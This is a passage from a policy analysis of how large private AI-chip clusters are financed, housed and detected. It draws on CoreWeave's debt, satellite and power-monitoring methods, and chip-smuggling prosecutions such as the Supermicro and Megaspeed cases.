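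A visit is less reliable if the inspector has a narrower purpose. Epoch AI describes a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Nvidia's staff wanted to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled and excludes attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently did not prevent the diversion. Even a thorough inspection shows only where the servers are that day, and the owner may move or sell them later.

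Checking a cloud company's customers is harder than checking its buildings. The company can produce contracts and show that its chips are busy, but its customers may themselves be front companies. An inspector then has to find out who owns them, using the same incomplete registers that make it hard to identify a chip buyer. The inspector could therefore confirm everything the company said about its site and power and still miss a breach of the November 2026 rule on renting to restricted customers.

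## How the largest clusters are funded and housed

A company can usually spend $2 million on servers from savings or an ordinary equipment budget without outside approval. Few private buyers have $4 billion in cash. Most would need investors, lenders, landlords or a server maker willing to extend credit, all of whom check the buyer first and keep records afterwards. They would also need a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. These requirements are probably the best support for Rahman's claim that large private purchases are easy to detect, though some buyers need no outside money.

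### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI clouds, listed its shares in March 2025 and has published detailed accounts since. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its investments, mostly in equipment, used $10.3 billion in 2025, while its operations brought in $3.1 billion. Lenders and shareholders supplied most of the rest. At the end of the year it owed $21.6 billion:

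| Type of borrowing | Amount owed | Who checks the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Loans backed by chips | $9.7 billion | Banks and investment funds |
| Bonds and convertible notes | $6.3 billion | Bond investors |
| Credit for servers and software | $4.2 billion | Mainly the suppliers |
| Revolving credit | $1.0 billion | Banks |
| Other | $0.4 billion | Various |

By November 2026 its debt was close to $47 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

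The loans backed by chips are the most useful to a monitor. The lenders commit a maximum sum, and CoreWeave draws on it as it buys equipment. The amount it can draw depends on the price of the servers. The lenders get the first claim on the shares of a CoreWeave subsidiary and on nearly everything the subsidiary owns. The agreement also restricts asset sales and further borrowing.

In March 2026 a group of banks and investors lent CoreWeave $8.5 billion, secured on chips and on Meta's contracts to use them. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) puts the value of those contracts at $19 billion or more. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the loan as non-recourse, with narrow exceptions. If Meta stopped paying, the lenders could generally claim only the pledged assets, so they had good reason to study both the chips and the contracts.

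Unlike a bank that only processes a payment, a lender that takes the chips as security knows what they are, what they cost and usually who will use them. If buyers financed all large purchases this way, recognising them would be nearly automatic.

But the lender mainly cares about being repaid, so a hidden buyer with plenty of money and a five-year contract could look like an excellent customer. Lenders have some reason to care about export rules, since they could lose their collateral after a violation, but they presumably rely heavily on what the borrower tells them. Some lenders also have no duty to report suspicions. For example, CoreWeave owes $273 million on a loan named after the investment firm Magnetar, and American investment advisers do not have to file suspicious activity reports until 2028.

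Lenders also learn less about the eventual user from newer loans. In August 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years. The customer contracts behind it average about three years, so nobody yet knows who will use the chips for roughly the last 40% of the loan. CoreWeave presents the longer loan term as a sign that lenders trust the chips to keep their value.

Customers and suppliers may soon replace many of the lenders. CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and its chief executive told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its spending in 2027. Nvidia had already bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. Nvidia knows more about the chips than any bank, but banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, and neither Nvidia nor customers who pay in advance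 have that duty.

### Leases, liens and insurance

A lien is a lender's legal claim on a borrower's property. An American lender normally protects its claim by filing a short notice with the state where the borrower is registered. Anyone can search these notices by the borrower's name, and they are among the few public records of a private loan. But a notice may describe the property only as "all assets", so a search for "GPU" could miss a loan worth billions. British lenders file a copy of the document that creates the claim, which usually gives more detail. In both countries the register is most useful to an investigator who already has a company's name and wants to know which lender to question.

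Landlords learn about a cluster early, some of them years before any chips arrive. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had signed leases worth $38.5 billion that would begin between 2026 and 2029. That sum excludes a lease on one 393-megawatt (MW) site, for which CoreWeave will pay between $13.5 billion and $14.4 billion over 16 years. Landlords also want assurance that the tenant can pay. Banks had issued $294 million in letters of credit for CoreWeave, mainly to guarantee its leases, and each bank had to assess CoreWeave's finances first.

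Lenders normally require insurance on their collateral, and an insurer covering $4 billion of servers will want to know the address, the value of the equipment and how well the building is protected against fire. This information could help an investigator confirm where chips are. But insurance policies are private, and American property insurers do not have to file suspicious activity reports.

### Does outside finance make secrecy impossible?

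Much of the public information about CoreWeave is available because it is a listed company. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 CoreWeave cut its forecast for that year's capital spending from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion, and told investors about a delayed building. A private company could have kept the delay from everyone except its landlord and its customer.

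A company can borrow billions without being listed. CoreWeave arranged its first large chip-backed loan, for up to $2.3 billion, in July 2023, 20 months before its shares began trading. At the end of that year, its ten data centres had 70 MW of power in total, less than one $4 billion cluster of H100s would need. CoreWeave had good reason to publicise its growth, but a similar borrower that wanted privacy could have asked its lenders for confidentiality.

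Publicly syndicated loans are much harder to keep secret than private ones. In 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $3.1 billion loan that Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) calls the first publicly syndicated financing of its type. The lenders can sell their shares to other investors, so many more people will examine the loan. A buyer with something to hide would probably prefer a few private lenders, even at a higher interest rate.

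So outside finance makes it very hard to build a large cluster without any outsider knowing, though it does not make the build public. A government can use its legal powers to get records from the lenders, landlords and insurers, as long as it has some reason to ask. This is stronger evidence that large builds can be detected than that they are already being detected.

### Everything else a cluster needs

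If a buyer's $4 billion budget had to cover the building and its electrical equipment as well as the computing hardware, about a third of it, or $1.3 billion, would go to the building and electrical equipment, based on the Bernstein estimate given earlier. The buyer would pay that money to builders, electricians and equipment makers, few of whom sell chips.

The table gives rough estimates for H100 clusters, assuming electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rents are based on the rate for CoreWeave's 393 MW site, about $2.2 million per MW a year, though a small tenant might well pay more. The other rows are judgements.

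| Need | $2 million | $30 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Server room or rented racks | Part of a data centre | A small data centre | A large building or campus |
| Cooling | Ordinary air conditioning | Chillers like a hospital's | Large chillers, perhaps cooling towers | Many large chillers or towers |
| Grid connection | Existing supply | Existing supply, perhaps upgraded | Its own transformers | Its own substation |
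| Electricity per year | $28,000 | $420,000 | $5.5 million | $55 million |
| Rent per year | $90,000 | $1.3 million | $18 million | $175 million |
| Technical staff | One, part-time | A few | Dozens | A hundred or more |

Nothing in the first column would look unusual in an office building. At $30 million, the landlord would notice the power and cooling, but many hospitals and factories use as much. At $400 million, the electricity company has to plan for the load, and a new building would need permits and contractors. At $4 billion, nearly every item is distinctive. Large transformers can take more than two years to arrive, so the orders and the grid application may reveal the project long before anyone pays for chips.

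Renting data-centre space removes many of these clues. CoreWeave's 43 data centres averaged about 20 MW each at the end of 2025, so a $400 million cluster would fill less than half of a typical one. The tenant would not need to pay a builder or order a transformer, because the landlord would already have done both, perhaps before the tenant company was founded. Staff are a weak clue at any budget, because every kind of data centre employs the same kinds of technicians.

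### What satellites and power records can reveal

In the appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues rate ways of finding clusters of different sizes. They consider satellite and aerial images very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. They rate power monitoring only for clusters of 10,000 or more, and consider it very useful for checking on another country but only somewhat useful for authorities searching their own.

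They also set deadlines for finding and registering existing clusters using all methods combined, including sales records and inspections. The last column compares these deadlines with the training times given earlier.

| Budget | H100s | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Deadline | Runs of 10²⁴ operations possible by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 40 | Not useful | Not useful | 2 years | 2 or 3 |
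| $30 million | 600 | Somewhat useful at best | Not useful | 100 days | 5 |
| $400 million | 7,900 | Between somewhat and very useful | Just below the rated sizes | 10 days | 7 |
| $4 billion | 79,000 | Very useful | Somewhat or very useful | 1 day | 7 |

A cluster of any of these sizes could therefore finish several banned training runs before its deadline. A monitor would need to find a new cluster's site before the chips start running, which is realistic for a large construction project but much less so for rented space.

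The ratings depend mostly on heat. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it sits outside the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A building for 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres, and 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on a building that small would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

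The $400 million cluster, at about 8 MW, falls in the range where cooling towers start to make sense. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classified satellite images and correctly identified every data centre above 10 MW. It missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Because the test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, it is unclear whether the program would detect this cluster. A human analyst or an intelligence agency might do better than the program.

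Newer chips make the problem harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which halves the power needed for the same work in about 18 months. The Rubin racks that $400 million buys have as much computing capacity as clusters that satellites are very good at finding, but they give off only about as much heat as 9,500 H100s. Detectability ratings would probably stay accurate for longer if they were based on megawatts instead of computing capacity.

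A $4 billion cluster would be harder to identify than to see. It would draw 79 MW at 1 kilowatt per chip, or about 103 MW at the rate Scher and Thiergart use. Scher and colleagues note that sites with very large power demands need transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images, and that burying the lines would be slow and also visible. But other businesses use this much electricity around the clock too. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A $4 billion AI cluster could therefore look like an average cryptocurrency mine if judged only by its electricity records. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to sites with unusually high consumption, even aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into AI clusters.

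Funding and housing a large cluster is harder if the owner is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They are mostly considering governments. A private owner has less control over airspace, utilities and local officials, so a hidden private site near the top of that range seems much less plausible.

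### Buyers who can pay for themselves

Hundreds of people are worth more than $4 billion, but most of their wealth is in shares or property. To spend it on servers, they have to sell something or borrow. Directors and senior officers of American listed companies must publicly report sales of their company's shares within two business days, but not what they plan to do with the money. An owner who borrows against shares deals with a private bank that probably knows them well. But the shares secure the loan, so the bank has no need to inspect the chips, and "investing in AI" is a believable reason for borrowing in 2026.

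A private company with large profits may be the hardest buyer to detect. Its money is legally earned, it already has accounts at major banks, and it may have an obvious use for accelerators. CoreWeave's customers include Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, two private trading firms that use a lot of computing power. If a firm like that bought $400 million of servers with its own cash, its bank would see a profitable client paying a well-known supplier. The purchase would involve no lender or lien, and the firm would have no public accounts.

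Criminal groups can also be rich enough. US prosecutors have sought to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin that they link to the head of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. But most large server makers expect ordinary money, so someone has to exchange the cryptocurrency first. Exchanging $4 billion over a year would mean about $11 million a day. An exchange or broker should ask where so much cryptocurrency came from, and public transaction records may let it trace the coins back to a crime.

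The best chance to stop the purchase is when the exchange converts the money into dollars, but the exchange can see only that the money is suspicious, not that the buyer plans to spend it on chips. After the conversion, the buyer's bank sees a company with dollars, and the server maker's bank sees a customer paying an invoice. FinCEN might be able to connect the conversion to the purchase if both the exchange and the server maker's bank filed reports. If only the exchange filed one, an analyst would probably treat the case as money laundering and might never learn about the cluster.

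A wealthy patron in a country that supervises its banks lightly has a different advantage, because the local bank may ask few questions, especially if it depends on the patron's business. But the payment still has to reach the seller's bank, usually through a correspondent bank. Those banks would probably examine $50 million from an unfamiliar company in a high-risk country more closely than the same sum from one in Ohio. A $4 billion cluster would use about 0.7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, enough to matter to a small country's national grid, so the government would almost certainly know about the site, though it might not tell anyone.

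These exceptions weaken the claim most for clusters that cost $400 million. Self-funded buyers are rare at $4 billion, and their buildings are conspicuous. Many more people and companies can fund a $400 million cluster themselves, and it can fit in rented space near or below the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

### Known buildings with unknown users

Many of the largest projects are public. A satellite-image specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that analysts can follow very large data-centre projects through commercial images and announcements of chip purchases. Before the chips arrived, CoreWeave publicly announced that it planned to spend up to $6 billion equipping a site in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that would start with 100 MW (insideHPC, *CoreWeave Reports Record Q3 Results*, 2025). That is somewhat more than the $4 billion cluster would need.

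Finding such a site is easy, but it gives a monitor no reason for suspicion. The announcement includes the operator, location, cost and power supply, but not necessarily who will use the chips or for what. Megaspeed's purchases were not secret either, and the dispute is mostly about where its chips went.

Public accounts reveal only the largest customers. American accounting rules require a company to report when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name that customer. For CoreWeave in 2026, the threshold is about $1.3 billion. A customer spending $400 million in a year would be far below it, and its contract would make up only 0.3% of the $132.5 billion in future revenue that CoreWeave expects from its customers. CoreWeave's shareholders might therefore not know who the customer was, though the company itself would. At $3 an hour per chip, $400 million rents about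 15,000 H100s for a year, enough for nearly five training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

Once a monitor knows where a cluster is, a power meter could help show what it is being used for. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, so a site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs at sites whose operators claimed to be running only finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than billing requires.

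The researchers also tried eight ways for an operator to hide training, and only one was effective. It could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required about two to four times as much computing for the same result. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a real data centre with many customers. Because the meter measures the whole site's power, it could show that someone was training a model, but not which customer.

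## What smuggling cases show at each size

The argument's fifth premise is that the alarm comes in time. No law yet requires private owners to register their clusters, so no one has been prosecuted for hiding one. The closest evidence comes from cases of accelerators smuggled to China. These schemes range from about $4 million to several billion dollars, and the court papers give enough dates and sums to compare them roughly with the reference budgets.

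### Five cases from $4 million to $4.6 billion

Guilty pleas support the account of the Hao Global case. The public accounts of the Janford Realtor, Earthmade and Supermicro cases come mainly from indictments, so they are allegations. US authorities have not charged Megaspeed.

| Case | Who bought | How payment moved | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | A Florida front company, with an Alabama electronics firm as supplier | Over $3.89 million in wires from China | Charges in November 2025 |
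| Hao Global | A Texas company | Over $50 million in wires from China, for chips worth $160 million | Guilty pleas in October 2025, separate charges against others |
| Earthmade Computer | A California computer seller | $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, for servers worth over $300 million | Charges in September 2026 |
| Supermicro | A Southeast Asian company that claimed to be the user | About $2.5 billion to Supermicro, through New York banks | Charges in March 2026; one defendant pleaded not guilty, another is a fugitive |
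| Megaspeed | A Singaporean cloud company | Not disclosed, apart from a reported loan from Alibaba | No charges; on a US trade blacklist since November 2026 |

The second table covers how each case began.

| Case | First known purchase or export | What first drew attention | First known official action | Did bank data start the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | Not disclosed | Police stopped two shipments, dates not disclosed | Not disclosed; used as evidence |
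| Hao Global | October 2024 | Not disclosed | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | Not disclosed; used as evidence |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 | Not disclosed | Indictment, September 2026 | Not disclosed; used as evidence |
| Supermicro | By mid-2024 | Not disclosed | A hold on shipments, date not disclosed | Not disclosed; used as evidence |
| Megaspeed | 2023 | The Commerce Department's own monitoring | Investigation opened in 2024 | Not disclosed |

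Megaspeed is the only one of the five cases in which officials have explained what started the investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reports that Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion. Commerce investigators later asked Nvidia for records of its sales, including indirect ones.

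Confidential bank reports may have prompted some of the other cases, but payments appear in the public record only as evidence. Prosecutors charged money laundering in both the Janford and Earthmade cases because US law also covers money sent into the country to promote smuggling, even if that money was legally obtained.

### Two schemes that the authorities interrupted

Janford Realtor did no real-estate business. According to Fortune (2025), two of the four defendants owned it, and the group found customers in China, then ordered Nvidia chips through Janford and another American company. *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* reports that the indictment lists nine wire transfers and that the laundering charges concern money from two Chinese companies. If those nine wires make up the whole $3.89 million, they averaged about $430,000 each.

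Money from China arriving at a Florida real estate agency could easily look like a property purchase. The agency's payments to an electronics supplier are harder to explain. A bank that compared them with its customer file would have had good reason to ask questions, but nobody has said whether any bank did.

The group allegedly exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement then stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s, according to the Department of Justice. If each supercomputer held eight chips, the stopped shipments contained 130 chips with about as much computing power as the 400 A100s, which Epoch AI counts as 126 H100-equivalents. So the authorities may have stopped about half of the computing power the scheme tried to export, which is a fairly good result for a purchase near the lowest reference budget.

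The Hao Global case was about forty times larger. The Department of Justice says that the company's owner and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, says 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China. At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, those would be worth $44 million to $62 million, so perhaps a third of the total by value arrived.

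A case in Taiwan is closer to the $30 million budget. In August 2026, prosecutors there charged a group with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million to China, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. PBS reports that the nine defendants include employees of Nvidia and Supermicro. If the charges are true, the sellers' own checks were unlikely to catch the scheme, because some of their employees knew about it. A bank has the advantage of being independent of the sellers.

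### Earthmade and the shipping companies

Earthmade Computer sold computers, so its bank had good reason to expect payments for servers. The company's owner allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, told the manufacturers they were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight companies send them on to China.

One order of 27 H100 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, according to Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The earlier estimate of $328,000 for an eight-chip server may therefore be slightly high. If Earthmade spent the whole $300 million on servers like these, it bought about 8,500 H100s, slightly more than in the $400 million cluster, whose price includes networking. Some of the servers had older A100s, so the computing capacity was probably lower.

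The payments did contain a warning sign. Two Malaysian shipping companies sent Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, or about $17.6 million a month (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Customers normally pay shipping companies to move goods, so it is odd for a shipping company to pay for the goods. Earthmade's bank could have noticed this without knowing anything about GPUs, though it would have had to look up the payers as well as its own customer.

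The destination wasn't especially well hidden either. A packing list showed the 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all of them had gone to China. It is unclear what the official did with this information. The American indictment came in September 2026, almost two years after the last of the $176 million arrived.

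In the Janford and Hao Global cases, the money came directly from China. Earthmade's payers were in Malaysia, and the companies in the two largest cases were in Thailand and Singapore. Banks are fairly good at spotting payments that involve a sensitive country, but the larger cases lacked that sign. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, but a well-funded scheme can presumably afford a more believable payer.

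### Supermicro and the OBON dispute

The seller's name, the size of the payments and their currency should have made the Supermicro case easy for financial monitoring to detect. The buyer paid a well-known server maker billions of dollars, and the payments passed through financial institutions in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

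The buyer also grew quickly. In the fiscal year ending June 2024, it was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer, with $99.7 million of purchases, as Fortune (2026) reports from the indictment. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), it provided one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025.

Prosecutors say a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker directed the purchases. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. These shipments, made over about three weeks, were worth more than the $400 million reference budget. If a bank had become suspicious on the first day and taken the full 30 days allowed to file a report, it would have filed after the last server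 had left.

Supermicro audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, about three months later. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. An audit at delivery might have found real servers, but they would probably still have gone to China afterwards.

The indictment refers to the buyer only as "Company-1". Bloomberg has identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. US officials say that Nvidia, whose chips were in the servers, should have realised that something was wrong. They estimate that the servers needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which OBON did not have. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation,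 so a site that large would have been reported in the news.

The officials' arithmetic looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought roughly 80,000 chips. At 1 kilowatt each, they would draw 80 megawatts. About half were B200s, which use considerably more power than H100s.

Nvidia rejects the idea that this was a warning sign. A spokesperson called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia also argues that lenders accept its servers as security, so a startup can use them to raise money and obtain infrastructure, including data-centre space. On this view, a company with chips but no building may be at an early stage.

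CoreWeave borrowed billions against its chips, and a rule that buyers must already have all the space they will ever need would exclude many honest companies. But CoreWeave also signed leases long before the equipment arrived. Servers lose value while they sit in boxes, so a startup with $2.5 billion of them and nowhere to run them would lose money quickly.

Nvidia's answer is probably reasonable for OBON's early orders but much less convincing for the spring of 2025. At Earthmade's prices, the $99.7 million that OBON reportedly spent in fiscal 2024 would buy about 2,800 H100s, which need around 3 megawatts, and a startup can rent space with that much power. The servers allegedly diverted in three weeks of spring 2025 would have needed at least 16 megawatts by themselves, if they were typical of OBON's purchases.

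Payment data could have shown how fast the orders were growing, but Nvidia says fast growth is normal for a startup. The officials' argument depends on comparing the orders with a building, and OBON's bank would have needed technical help to do that.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought its chips openly and was an official Nvidia cloud partner. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to customs records cited in Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, counts these imports from 2023, the year some reports say the company was founded. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) says the company dates from 2015 and took its present name in 2023.

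Megaspeed's accounts are strange enough to interest a financial investigator. Khaleej Times reports that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but that it used only $844,555 of cash for investing activities that year. Presumably, it received most of its equipment on credit or somebody else paid for it. Grunewald cites a report that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. According to Protos, the short seller Culper Research found that the Malaysian unit had pledged its equipment to an Alibaba procurement arm in June 2024.

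Monitoring the buyer's bank account may reveal almost nothing about a purchase worth billions if a lender or customer pays the supplier directly. The payment still passes through the payer's bank and the supplier's bank, but the payment messages don't have to include the name of the company that receives the chips.

The US government noticed Megaspeed fairly early. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and that September an official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia because of suspicions about how much the company was buying. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times report, says officials worried that some of the equipment, which was still in its boxes, could easily be shipped elsewhere. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

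Megaspeed kept buying, and Protos reports that it completed a bulk purchase in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a rule requiring permits for chip exports to Southeast Asia was due to start. The servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China in the same weeks. A rush of orders before a deadline is weak evidence of smuggling, because lawful buyers have the same reason to hurry.

In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed an executive, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month. The Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, until November 2026. That was 26 months after the visit to Malaysia. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion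 but does not say that any occurred.

The evidence of diversion is disputed. Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips in an audit in late 2025. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed says there is no evidence of any violation and that it is "a compliant and legitimate company", according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

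In November 2026, Bloomberg reported a possible link between Megaspeed and smuggled chips at a data centre in Shanghai. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) summarises the report as saying that a Chinese company founded by a former Megaspeed executive had obtained the chips, and that the data centre had links to Megaspeed. The opening of the Bloomberg report does not say how the chips reached China.

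Much of the delay arose because officials lacked proof that Megaspeed had broken a rule. They knew that the company was buying a great many chips, roughly where it kept them and who some of its customers were. But until the rule of November 2026, it could generally rent its chips to Chinese customers lawfully, provided that neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

### Delay compared with training time

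The next table compares the delay in each case with the time a single owner of the chips would have needed for a training run at each of two thresholds. The first threshold is the draft treaty's and the second is California's. The delay runs from the first known purchase or export to charges, a guilty plea or blacklisting. For Megaspeed, the table counts only the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at first.

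| Case | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 126 | 3 months | 25 years | 13 months |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 7 days | 21 months | 12 months |
| Earthmade Computer | 8,500 | 33 hours | 4.5 months | About 3 years |
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 2 hours | 8 days | At least 20 months |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 2.5 hours | 10 days | About 3 years |

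The Earthmade figure is estimated above from the price of one order, and the others are Epoch AI's. The training times based on these figures are all too short, because the chips arrived gradually and many probably went to different buyers. The delays overstate how long investigators took to act, because investigators often act before they announce anything, as they did when they stopped Janford's later shipments.

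Even so, the gaps are large. Janford's 400 A100s could have completed four runs at the lower threshold before the charges became public. At the higher threshold, Earthmade's chips could have finished several runs, but neither Janford's nor Hao Global's could have finished one. Slow enforcement may be acceptable for a small cluster if the concern is a 2026 frontier model, but even a six-month delay is too long for clusters costing $400 million or more.

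The large schemes lasted longer than the small ones, the opposite of what we would expect if large purchases were easier to detect. Selection may partly explain this, because small schemes that no one discovers never appear in the table. Prosecutors may also spend longer on a large case, or let it continue while they identify more of the people involved. But a buyer like OBON or Megaspeed also had a more plausible reason to buy accelerators than a realtor did.

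One attempt failed much earlier. Three men allegedly began conspiring in mid-2023 to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Nvidia says the men did not pass its checks and never received GPUs from it, as CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports. The charges came in 2026, but by then the delay mattered little. A seller can refuse a doubtful order within days, without having to prove a crime.

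### What share of smuggling leads to charges

According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations. Estimating what share of all smuggling such cases represent requires comparing the chips involved in the charges with an estimate of all smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions includes four schemes that US prosecutors have pursued: Supermicro, Hao Global, Janford and a smaller one involving ALX Solutions. Together they total about 144,500 H100-equivalents. Adding 8,500 for Earthmade, which prosecutors charged after Epoch AI published its table, gives roughly 153,000.

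Estimates of the total vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025. Epoch AI combined two estimates of its own, one based on known diversions and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much they sell.

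| Estimate of all smuggling through 2025 | H100-equivalents, central (range) | Charged share, central (range) |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 34% (12% to 79%) |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 23% (10% to 53%) |
| Epoch AI, from Chinese sellers only | 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million) | 22% (7% to 67%) |

The 23% in the middle row is partly circular, because Epoch AI's total already depends on its assumed detection rate of about a quarter. The last row is based on counting sellers, which doesn't require a detection rate, and it gives nearly the same answer. This mildly supports the estimate, but the range is so wide that the agreement could be luck.

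The Supermicro case also accounts for more than 90% of the charged capacity by itself. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, or about a fifth. If only that fifth counts, the charged total falls to around 41,000 H100-equivalents and the central share to 6%. Epoch AI thinks at least half of the servers were diverted, which would give a share of about 12%. Before prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, the same calculation would have given less than 1%.

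Cases outside the United States change the result less. In July 2026 the Singapore police said three companies in the Aperia group, a cloud provider, would face fraud charges for allegedly telling server makers that an Aperia company was the end user. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 H100s to that case and 5,600 to another involving Li Ming. Including both cases would raise the central share from 23% to 26%. Also including all 50,000 of Megaspeed's initially missing chips would raise it to 42%. However, nobody has charged Megaspeed, and Nvidia says it has since found nearly all of those chips.

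The totals could also be too low. Grunewald cites a report that the former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. If it is true, one person's contacts handled more chips than CNAS's median estimate for all of 2024. It is unknown how much these shipments overlap with the other cases.

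For the fifth premise, the share of smuggling that the authorities stopped in time matters more than the share that eventually led to charges. Janford's stopped shipments contained perhaps 130 chips. If two-thirds of Hao Global's $160 million of chips also failed to arrive, that would add about 3,500 at $30,000 each. Together they would be about 2% of the charged capacity and 0.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling. The real figure must be higher, because customs seizures and sales that a supplier quietly refuses rarely appear in indictments, but it would have to be many times higher for most smuggling to be stopped in time.

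### From smuggling to a hidden private cluster

Most of these chips went to buyers in China, and a private group hiding a cluster in its own country would face different risks. A smuggler has to get the goods across a border, which involves freight companies, false shipping papers and a misleading statement to the seller about who will use the servers. Much of the evidence in the five cases concerns these steps. Someone assembling an unregistered cluster in Ohio could give the seller a real address and paperwork that is accurate except for the owner's name.

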